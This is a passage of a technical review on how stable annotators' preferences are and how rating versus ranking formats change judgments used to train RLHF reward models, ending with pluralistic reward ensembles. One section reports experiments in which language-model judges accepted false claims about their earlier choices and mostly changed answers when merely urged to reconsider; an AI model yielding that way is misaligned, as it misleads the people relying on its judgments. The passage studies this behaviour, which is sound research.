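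In the second study, 138 students did the matching task in one session and either chose or rated in another, about two weeks apart. The programme that saved more lives won 59% of the time in matching and 44% in the other tasks. For the chest pain pair, 33% of responses switched in the direction Lemli and Landy had predicted, but 14% switched the other way. So almost half of the responses were inconsistent, while the net shift was 19 percentage points. Some of the switching was probably inattention or wavering, so counting every contradiction as an effect of the task would overstate that effect.

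The third study compared joint evaluation with sequential evaluation, in which participants see every programme but only one at a time. Annotators do something similar when they score one response after another. When participants saw the programmes side by side, they rated those that saved more lives as more ethical, by about half a standard deviation (0.49). When they saw them one at a time, they rated the two kinds almost equally (0.02). With eczema as the symptom, for example, the average ratings were 6.73 and 5.27 in joint evaluation, but 5.88 and 5.86 in sequential evaluation.

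Here too, the preference faded but did not reverse. Sequential evaluation may understate the effect, because participants could remember earlier programmes and compare against them. The sample is weak because about half of the participants failed a comprehension check. Lemli and Landy excluded them but got substantively the same results with everyone included.

Choices and side-by-side ratings did not differ significantly in either of the first two studies. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result suggests that seeing both options matters more than whether people choose between them or rate them. Developers who want scores might therefore do better to have annotators score two responses together than one at a time.

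### Ratings and rankings of chatbot responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early demonstration of this difference with chatbot responses. The researchers collected judgments of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in two formats. In the ratings format, annotators scored a single response from 1 to 7. In the rankings format, they saw two responses to the same instruction and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into rankings, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4.

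The two formats disagreed in 59.4% of 500 comparisons by people and in 58% of about 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT at the time. The paper's introduction swaps the two percentages, but its tables support the order given here. The tables also show that most of the disagreements were not reversals, in which each format favors a different response.

| Result of the two formats | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
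|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Tie in ratings, winner in rankings | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Winner in ratings, tie in rankings | 17.5% | 19.4% |

Only 14.2% of the human comparisons were true reversals, with a different winner in each format. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. These cases may mean only that the rating scale was too coarse, since two responses can both deserve a 6 even though one is slightly better.

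People also disagree when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the combined verdict of three others and found 62.7% agreement. They gave half a point when only one side called a tie. The same scoring can be applied to the two formats:

$$40.6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 45.0 = 63.1.$$

The ratings agreed with the rankings about as well as one person agreed with three others, and both levels of agreement were low. If the ratings and rankings were unrelated but had the same proportions of ties and winners, they would still score about 56%, because mismatched ties earn half a point. Much of the 59.4% disagreement therefore looks like ordinary noise, so the figure doesn't measure the share of preferences that the format changed.

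The two agreement figures aren't strictly comparable. The figure for the formats compares the combined verdict of three people with that of three others, and combining answers should remove some noise. If the format made no difference, agreement might therefore have been higher than 63%, so the format may have a real effect, though its size is unknown. Also, 13 people gave the ratings and a different 13 gave the rankings, so the human data can't show whether any individual would have contradicted themselves.

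GPT-3.5-Turbo made both the side-by-side and the one-at-a-time judgments, so differences between people can't explain its inconsistencies. But some of its ties came from the order of the responses, because Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie whenever swapping the order changed the winner. In a smaller test, GPT-4 was inconsistent in 50% of comparisons.

In a further test, annotators saw two responses together and scored both. Their scores disagreed with the one-at-a-time ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Seeing both responses may change the judgment even when people answer with numbers, but without a measure of how often annotators repeat their own scores, the test can't separate that effect from noise.

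The annotators' explanations give some idea of what might change between the two formats. In one case, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the dense response by itself marked it down for its density. In another, the raters favoured the denser response, while those comparing preferred accuracy. Because density lowered ratings in one case and raised them in the other, a developer couldn't correct for it with a simple rule.

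### Training and testing in the same format

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. They had Alpaca generate 64 responses to each new instruction and selected the response that each reward model scored highest. Annotators then judged the selected responses against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that evaluation favours the model trained in the same format. When people judged by ranking, randomly chosen Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time, compared with 39.2% for responses picked by the model trained on ratings and 45.1% for those picked by the model trained on rankings. When people judged by rating, the ratings-trained model improved on random choice by 5 points and the rankings-trained model by 4.3.

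The rankings-trained model led by almost 6 points under rankings, but under ratings the other model led by less than 1 point, which is too little to call a reversal. Ties may explain part of the change. They count as half a win, so a format that produces more ties pulls all win rates towards 50% and makes the models look more alike. Still, a developer would have seen a clear reason to prefer the rankings-trained model when testing with rankings, but almost none when testing only with ratings.

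### The same experts in both formats

A better test has the same people judge the same things in both formats. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 experts and 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts judged paintings of flowers and birds, five judged landscapes, and five judged figures. They rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared paintings in pairs, with ties allowed.

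Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking of 50 paintings and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the five rankings agreed. W runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and it averaged 0.697 for the ratings and 0.795 for the comparisons. The comparisons produced more agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the gain tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

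Experts judging the same paintings therefore seemed to disagree more when they gave scores than when they made comparisons. A five-point scale forces many of the 50 paintings into ties, which hides small differences. Each painting also appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert, which averages out more noise than a single rating can, but Zhao and colleagues found that the advantage of comparisons remained when they equalised the number of judgments. The gap can't be due to some experts being generally harsher, because Kendall's W uses only how each expert ranked the paintings.

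It is risky to treat disagreement in ratings as disagreement in taste, because some of the disagreement disappeared when the same experts compared the paintings directly. This study doesn't show whether the same would happen with moral or political questions, where raters would lack the experts' shared training.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides data for such a test with chatbot responses. It took 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts and had 25 people rate every response. These ratings and a set of pairwise comparisons total 31,250 human judgments. With 25 ratings per response, researchers can see how opinions spread, which they can't see from the combined verdict of three annotators.

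### When the judge is an AI system

Language models that act as judges also give different verdicts in the two formats. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the term "score-comparison inconsistency" for cases where a lower-scoring response beats a higher-scoring one in a direct comparison. It also found that some of the judges' comparisons were intransitive.

When responses are scored one at a time, their scores often differ too little to show which response is better. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had AI judges score the same response ten times and found that the scores varied from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale. Responses that had won earlier comparisons nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, but those that had lost scored only slightly lower.

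A finer scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When the researchers showed it both responses together, it almost always picked a winner, even though it could call a tie. On 7,000 matched pairs, these comparisons recovered information about quality that was lost in the tied scores.

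But a judge can also pick a winner when it has little basis for one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small, now outdated models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, and neither difference was significant. Both still picked winners in side-by-side comparisons, but on many questions with nearly equal scores, the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

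When two responses tie in separate ratings but one wins side by side, the rating scale may have been too coarse to show a difference, or the comparison may have forced the judge to make a distinction that wasn't there. Repeating the comparison, including with the responses swapped, helps show which happened. If the same response keeps winning, the judge is responding to something in it. If the winner keeps changing, the comparison probably forced the verdict.

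Even a response that wins consistently may win for a poor reason. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that comparing responses makes both people and AI judges more sensitive to length and tone, although it also brings AI judges' verdicts closer to people's. In the dinnerware study, comparison drew attention to something useful, but it can make a trivial difference just as visible. Length is also hard to evaluate alone, because a reader can't tell whether 200 words is short or long without seeing an alternative. The bias isn't universal, since Bansal and colleagues found that the responses people preferred and rejected had the same average length.

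Close pairs cause much of the inconsistency between the two formats. In the human data from Bansal and colleagues, the ratings of the two responses differed more when the formats agreed than when they conflicted. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most of an AI judge's measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering the overall ranking. If so, the inconsistency is less of a problem for a developer who wants to find the best responses. A pluralistic reward model has a harder job, because it must also match the fraction of annotators who prefer each response in a close pair.

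## Do annotators give the same answer when asked again?

Developers usually train reward models on data in which each annotator judges a given pair of responses only once, so they can't tell whether the annotator would give the same answer again. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several survey questions about politics correlated only weakly with their own answers to the same questions at another time. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, take the weak correlations to suggest that many respondents had no stable attitude to report.

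A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the spread of answers changes a lot when a survey adds a "don't know" option. Annotators have another reason to give them, because answering is their job.

In 1992, John Zaller offered another explanation for unstable answers. He argued that people hold many considerations about a political topic, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose an annotator has ten considerations about whether a chatbot should give blunt medical advice, seven in favour and three against, and answers from the first one she thinks of. She will favour bluntness 70% of the time, and the probability that two of her answers match is

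$$0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58.$$

She will therefore contradict herself on 42% of repeats, even though she clearly leans one way. Someone who has no opinion and guesses will do so on 50%. A developer who repeated only a few questions couldn't tell the two apart, although the first has views about medical advice that a chatbot could learn from.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference can be reasonable, for example when an annotator picks A in 75% of contexts. They object that a model of random choice treats this annotator the same as one who has no preference, or one whose answers depend on the prompt's wording or the order of the responses.

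### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and in the second of the two studies they appeared twice per session. The researchers switched the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of the facts about them to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

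They designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years and could work longer hours afterwards, but had no dependents and had waited three years. The table gives the second study's results for the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

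| Repeated pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Answers matching the person's own usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People were almost perfectly stable on the easy pairs. On controversial ones, Boerstler and colleagues say that about 10% to 18% of answers changed, though the averages in their tables range from 10% to 14%. They count an answer as changed if it differs from the one the person gave more often. By this measure, even someone who answered the same pair 20 times by flipping a coin would look about 59% stable, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

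The figures are also higher than they would be if each person had answered only twice. If everyone made their usual choice 86.4% of the time, two answers from the same person would match about 76% of the time.

Still, 86% is far above the coin-flipping figure of 59%. Choices on the second controversial pair split almost evenly, but if everyone had been undecided, stability would have been close to 59%. Most of the split must have come from people who usually favoured different patients. A reward model fitted to it would be learning something about the participants, at least as they were during those two weeks.

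Some participants split their answers to a controversial pair almost evenly, while others always gave the same one. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes, because on the controversial pairs people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On the second pair, for example, those answers took 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The amount of information doesn't seem to explain the changes either, since the patients in one easy pair differed on all five features and people's answers were still 99% stable.

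The best predictor of whether a participant's answers were stable was how close the decision was for that person. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then calculated a priority score for each patient. Answers tended to be less stable when the two patients' scores were closer. This fits the earlier example of accuracy and kindness, where a small change in emphasis reversed the answers of only those annotators whose weights were near the tipping point.

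Some of the changed answers may come from indifference. A participant who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose differently on Monday and Tuesday without changing her values. But her recorded choices would look the same if she were torn between the patients or had changed her mind.

The studies may also overstate how stable annotators' answers are. Participants who stayed for several sessions may have been unusually conscientious, and Hoeffler and Ariely found that repeated choices can stabilize preferences. On the other hand, the patients were hypothetical, and doctors or people waiting for a kidney might answer differently.

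### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in data about chatbots. They sorted annotators' answers into four types and recommended a different treatment for each.

| Type of answer | Where it comes from | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference | Ratings swing widely with no plausible reason | Exclude it or give it less weight |
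| Constructed preference | The annotator assembles a view while answering | The answer changes with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the response or the task | An obvious failure gets a high score | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real value or taste, perhaps not fully settled | The answer usually survives repetition and rewording | Train on it and use pluralistic methods |

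Only the last type clearly calls for a model that preserves disagreement. If 40 of 100 annotators prefer B because they have different values, a pluralistic model should represent them, but if they prefer B because they misunderstood the instructions, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

Asking annotators the same question again won't reveal that they interpret it differently from each other. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, but they will disagree with each other even if they have the same values. To find this out, a developer has to interview annotators or compare how different groups use the word.

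### Repeated ratings in PRISM

PRISM, published by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, is a dataset of conversations in which people rated chatbots' responses out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for cases where one person had rated nearly the same material more than once. They found 683 such pairs of ratings, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%).

Not all of these are contradictions. When the researchers required identical responses as well as identical prompts, only 65 of the 136 remained. In the other 71, the annotator may have been reacting to a difference between the responses. Requiring the responses to come from the same AI model left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points.

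The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar prompts they rated. This figure seems to come from a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs matched by prompt. PRISM's participants usually rated several models' responses to the same opening message, so many of these pairs probably compare different responses, which people would be expected to score differently.

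Some of the 44 strict cases are hard to explain as considered judgments. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third rated a response that only repeated the prompt at 47 on one occasion and at 1 on another.

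Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had already discarded every case in which the scores differed by less than 15 points, so, as they acknowledge, their sample can't show how common each type is among annotators' answers in general.

The classification also depends heavily on the topic. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to hold a preference about them. But the scores alone hardly distinguish the two main types, since they changed by an average of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. Someone who rates a greeting differently on two occasions may also have compared it with different alternatives, since PRISM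 often presented several responses together.

### The same request in different words

To study wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PLURIHARMS*, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), who asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. They included many borderline requests because they wanted to study disagreement.

No request appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar ones and judged three pairs to be equivalent. One pair was about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, another about looking for weaknesses in an app, and the third about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs. An annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One annotator gave one reactor request a score of 100 and the other a score of 0.

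| Pair | Average rating of first version | Average rating of second version | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

About the same share of people sharply changed their ratings of the app and the reactor. For the app, increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, so the average moved by only 1 point. For the reactor, the average was 15 points lower for the second version. A model fitted only to average ratings would be nearly unaffected by the changes for the app, but its predictions for the reactor would depend on which version people rated.

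But the two versions may not be equivalent. The first reactor request mentions "ignoring alarms" and rapidly increasing reactivity, which sounds like sabotage. The second mentions maximizing power output, which an annotator might take for a reckless attempt to produce more electricity. In the app pair, one version asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps without that assurance. In another pair, about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated protective purpose as a real difference, so by their own standard the app requests may differ too.

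The 16.7% combines the effect of new wording with changes annotators would have made anyway, because this study, like the tests by Bansal and colleagues, didn't measure how often people change their answers when the wording stays the same. A researcher could separate the two by giving some annotators the same version twice and others both versions, with the same delay.

A survey by Ghafouri and colleagues is too small to settle the matter. They asked 15 people to rate two reworded pairs, found a statistically significant shift in one pair, and reported that about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by at least 15 points.

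### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator in PluriHarms. They grouped the requests into themes such as child harm and privacy, measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random groups of that person's ratings. Annotators with below-median ratios rated requests an average of 13 points more harmful than the others did. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

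They conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. But the ratio measures variation across different requests, which consistent people should rate differently. Suppose a theme contains five requests of increasing severity. One annotator rates them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The second annotator's ratings vary much more, but she may give the same ratings if asked again next week.

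People who rate near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which could produce part of the negative correlation. Dividing by each person's ordinary variation corrects for this if they rate everything high, but not fully if they rate most requests about child harm near 100 and other requests lower. A developer who removed annotators with high ratios might therefore lose people who distinguish carefully between requests on the same theme and keep those who treat the whole theme as forbidden.

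Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's harm verdict for 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether most rated a request above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the half with lower ratios changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the half with higher ratios changed it on 11.

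The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these, 28 out of 150. If so, filtering out the more inconsistent half of the annotators changed 17 verdicts, or about 11%. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because the dataset contains many borderline requests and a panel of five could easily decide those either way. Comparing two random halves of the annotators would show how many verdicts change without filtering for inconsistency.

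These problems weaken the case for removing annotators with high ratios, but they don't show that annotators are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Annotators who don't notice a swapped choice

Another way to test a preference is to tell people they chose something they rejected. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked people to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

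In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same thing with chatbot responses. Fifty online participants each picked the better response in 20 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, they saw a new page with only the response they had selected and had to give a reason for choosing it. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected.

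Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by describing the link with Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

Failing to notice the swap doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary, because someone can choose an answer for a good reason, forget its exact wording and trust the next page. To notice the swap, participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, without seeing both of them or the labels A and B. They also had to suspect the website of giving them false information.

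Their explanations suggest that many participants retained something of their original choice. In 69 of the 200 undetected cases (34.5%), the reason they gave matched the response they had originally chosen. In 42 cases (21%), it matched the substituted response, as in the Lucifer example. In the rest, participants gave vague reasons such as "Good response. I like it". Wu also counted a swap as undetected if a participant criticised the displayed response without saying that they hadn't chosen it.

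The experiment shows that a written explanation is poor evidence that an annotator made a considered choice. It doesn't show how often annotators would choose the same response again, because participants never repeated a comparison. Wu lists this kind of retest as future work. Ordinary annotation records the original choice without a swap, so the 91% doesn't estimate the share of wrong labels in a dataset.

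Misleading people about what they chose can affect what they choose later. Wu cites studies in which manipulated choices of faces carried over into people's later choices, and secretly reversing their answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. So even if annotators had a preference before the swap, the swap may have changed it.

AI judges have a similar problem. Wu told fifteen language models, most of them now outdated, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine nearly always corrected the false statement while their earlier answer and reasons were still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false statements when its first answer included reasons, but 52% when it didn't. When Wu reported the models' choices correctly but urged them to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time.

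### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how much wrong labels reduce a reward model's accuracy. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on 160,800 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the comparisons. Wu measured accuracy as the share of separate, unaltered comparisons in which the model scored the preferred response higher.

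Swapping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, swapping 20% lowered it by 2.5, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

Simple arithmetic explains why the two measures behave so differently. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers A, and a random share $s$ of the labels is then swapped, the share of labels favouring A becomes

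$$p' = (1-s)p+s(1-p).$$

With $p=0.60$ and $s=0.20$, this is 0.56. A still wins, so a test that checks only which response scores higher won't detect the swapping, but the Bradley-Terry gap falls from 0.405 to 0.241. If all annotators prefer A, the same rate of swapping produces an 80/20 split, which looks like a minority preferring B even though no annotator does.

A pluralistic reward model that matched the 80/20 split perfectly would assign a fifth of its weight to a view that nobody holds.

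Wrong labels also affect which responses a reward model selects. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model select the one it scored highest. When half the labels were swapped, the selected responses scored no better than random ones under the model trained on the original labels. But the model trained on the swapped labels gave its selected responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the responses were improving.

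In a further experiment, Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs whose responses differed least according to the model. This nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. So close pairs matter a great deal, and they are also the ones on which people waver. But wavering should do less harm than these reversals, because an annotator who wavers picks each response some of the time instead of consistently picking the opposite one.

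### Agreement with oneself and with others

If annotators have lasting differences in values, each should agree with their own earlier answers more than with other people's. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that researchers should measure both kinds of agreement, because agreement between people doesn't show whether each person's answers are stable. Language researchers rarely report self-agreement, but Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items to measure it would add only $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat.

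In the kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, the predictions of two models of the same person matched on 80% of pairs on average, compared with 73% for models of different people.

People therefore resembled their earlier selves more than they resembled others, but by less than one might expect. The method probably understates the difference. Sixty choices aren't enough to learn a rule exactly, so even models of an imaginary participant who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89% of pairs. The comparisons between different people also used models trained on all of each person's sessions, which should have made those models less noisy.

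For chatbot responses, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest. Participants compared two answers to questions they had really asked ChatGPT, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten people repeated 75 of the comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. If everyone wavered to the same degree, this would mean choosing their favourite answer about 80% of the time, since

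$$0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68.$$

The rate was 74% where people had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". That is the expected pattern, but the sample is small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless restricted their tests to comparisons with a "much better" answer. This restriction makes sense for predicting clear preferences, but it would remove many of the close pairs whose split a pluralistic model is meant to match.

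*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collects published rates of agreement between different people, which are 73% to 77% for text summaries and 63% for the Anthropic dataset that Wu used. The 68% from the retest falls between these figures, but the tasks differ too much to show whether annotators agree with themselves more than with others. A fair test would have the same group judge the same pairs twice.

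How often annotators agree with themselves depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which often repeat phrases. When a phrase came up again weeks or months later, the expert made the same decision more than 99% of the time. The expert could reapply the rules of grammar without remembering the earlier decision.

Interpretation is much less stable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story, then repeated the task at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the expert's rounds, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only from 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity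 can't explain the changes, though a single reader may not be typical.

Even judgments about errors can be unstable. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), evaluators marked mistakes in AI-generated descriptions of video clips and later marked some of the descriptions again. For the Italian descriptions, kappa between the two rounds was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing but 0.19 for missing names. An annotator who overlooks a missing name once has probably made a slip, and her values needn't have changed. Instability alone doesn't show that someone constructed a preference.

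The clearest evidence that annotators give consistent answers comes from similarity judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, in the opposite order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Correlations between different annotators were moderate, at about 0.45 for similarity of meaning and 0.69 for similarity of form. Rating changes and correlations aren't directly comparable, but the small changes suggest that much of the disagreement between annotators came from stable differences in how they judged similarity.

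*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) points the other way. Two annotators scored how subjective a set of texts was and later rescored 250 of them. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. Perhaps they had come to understand the task in the same way. But the 250 included texts on which their first scores had been far apart, and unusually large disagreements tend to shrink on a second attempt even if nobody has learned anything.

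Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted people's harm ratings better when the researchers adapted them to individual annotators. This is indirect evidence that annotators differ in steady ways, because if their disagreement were only random, a person's past ratings wouldn't help predict how she differs from others. Part of the improvement may come from learning that some people give higher scores to everything, which needn't reflect different values. The result also doesn't show that the same person would give the same ratings months later.

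A group's overall preferences can be steady even when its members' individual answers aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured which ad placements people preferred in chatbot responses. The researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. Both halves came from people who had used the same interface, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a different question.

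A stable split between two answers doesn't show that each person would answer the same way again. If each of 100 annotators has a 60% chance of choosing A each time, two rounds will both give a split of about 60/40, but about 48 people will have changed their answer.

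## How do pluralistic reward models turn disagreement into a training target?

Pluralistic reward models differ in the annotator data they use, what they fit to those data, and what they assume stays the same from one question to the next. To see why this matters, suppose a hundred annotators judge two answers to a medical question, one more accurate and the other more detailed. Forty always prefer the accurate answer and thirty always prefer the detailed one. The other thirty choose the accurate answer when comparing the two side by side, but score the detailed one higher when rating each alone.

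The accurate answer wins 70 to 30 when people compare the answers side by side, but loses 40 to 60 when they rate them separately. If a developer collects both kinds of judgment from everyone and pools them, 110 of the 200 judgments favor the accurate answer. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model would reduce this 55/45 split to a score gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

### Matching the split with several reward functions

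Halpern and colleagues use the split without recording who voted for what. They fit an ensemble, a small set of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1. For a prompt $x$ and two responses, the ensemble's prediction is the total weight of the functions that score $y_1$ above $y_2$:

$$\hat{p}=\sum_{j\,:\,r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)}\alpha_j.$$

Each function casts its whole weight for one response, however narrow the gap between its two scores. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if its average squared error is at most $\varepsilon$:

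$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p}-p^{*})^2\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

The average is over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting language model. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 means the ensemble typically misses the annotator fraction by about 10 percentage points.

In the example, two reward functions fit the pooled data with zero error. One ranks the accurate answer first and has a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks the detailed answer first and has a weight of 0.45. But a chatbot that picked a function at random for each reply, according to these weights, would act on a preference for detail 45% of the time, although only thirty people hold that preference in both formats. The preference for accuracy also gets too much weight, 55% instead of 40%. Neither function can represent the remaining thirty people, whose ranking changes with the format, because each function ranks the two answers the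 same way however the developer asks.

A model that fits the pooled data perfectly is also wrong for both formats. Its prediction of 55% misses the side-by-side share of 70% and the separate-ratings share of 40% by 15 points each, a squared error of 0.0225 for each format.

### How many reward functions it takes

An ensemble containing every annotator's own reward function would fit perfectly, but nobody observes those functions in full, and running thousands of them would be impractical. Halpern and colleagues show that a smaller ensemble can also fit perfectly. For a single prompt with $m$ possible responses, some ensemble of at most $m(m-1)/2+1$ functions fits every fraction exactly. With ten responses, that is at most 46 functions.

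But they prove that no algorithm can find that ensemble in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This holds even if the developer knows every annotator fraction exactly.

One difficulty is that some sets of fractions can't come from any group of people with consistent rankings. Suppose 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Anyone who ranks the three responses can hold at most two of these preferences, so the percentages can total at most 200%, but here they total 210%. The proof shows that even checking whether a set of fractions is possible is NP-hard.

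Halpern and colleagues assume that every annotator has a consistent ranking, which rules out sets of preference fractions that no ensemble could match. A developer who mixes formats could still get such a set. If people compared A with B and B with C side by side, but rated A and C separately, the fractions preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A could add up to more than 200%, even if everyone was consistent within each format.

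An approximate fit is much easier. Draw $k$ annotators at random and give each one's reward function an equal weight. If a share $p$ of the population prefers $y_1$, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\le\frac{1}{4k}.$$

At least one draw must do at least as well as the average draw, so a suitable ensemble exists with $k=\lceil 1/(4\varepsilon)\rceil$ functions. As in an opinion poll, the required number doesn't depend on the size of the population. Achieving an error of 10 points takes at most 25 functions, and an error of 5 points takes at most 100.

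The proof shows that a good ensemble exists, but it relies on annotators' complete reward functions, so it doesn't give a developer a way to build one. The proof also covers only the error from using too few functions. In the example, pooling the formats causes an error of 0.0225, about the same as the bound for an ensemble of eleven functions, and adding hundreds more wouldn't reduce that error.

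### Training the ensemble in stages

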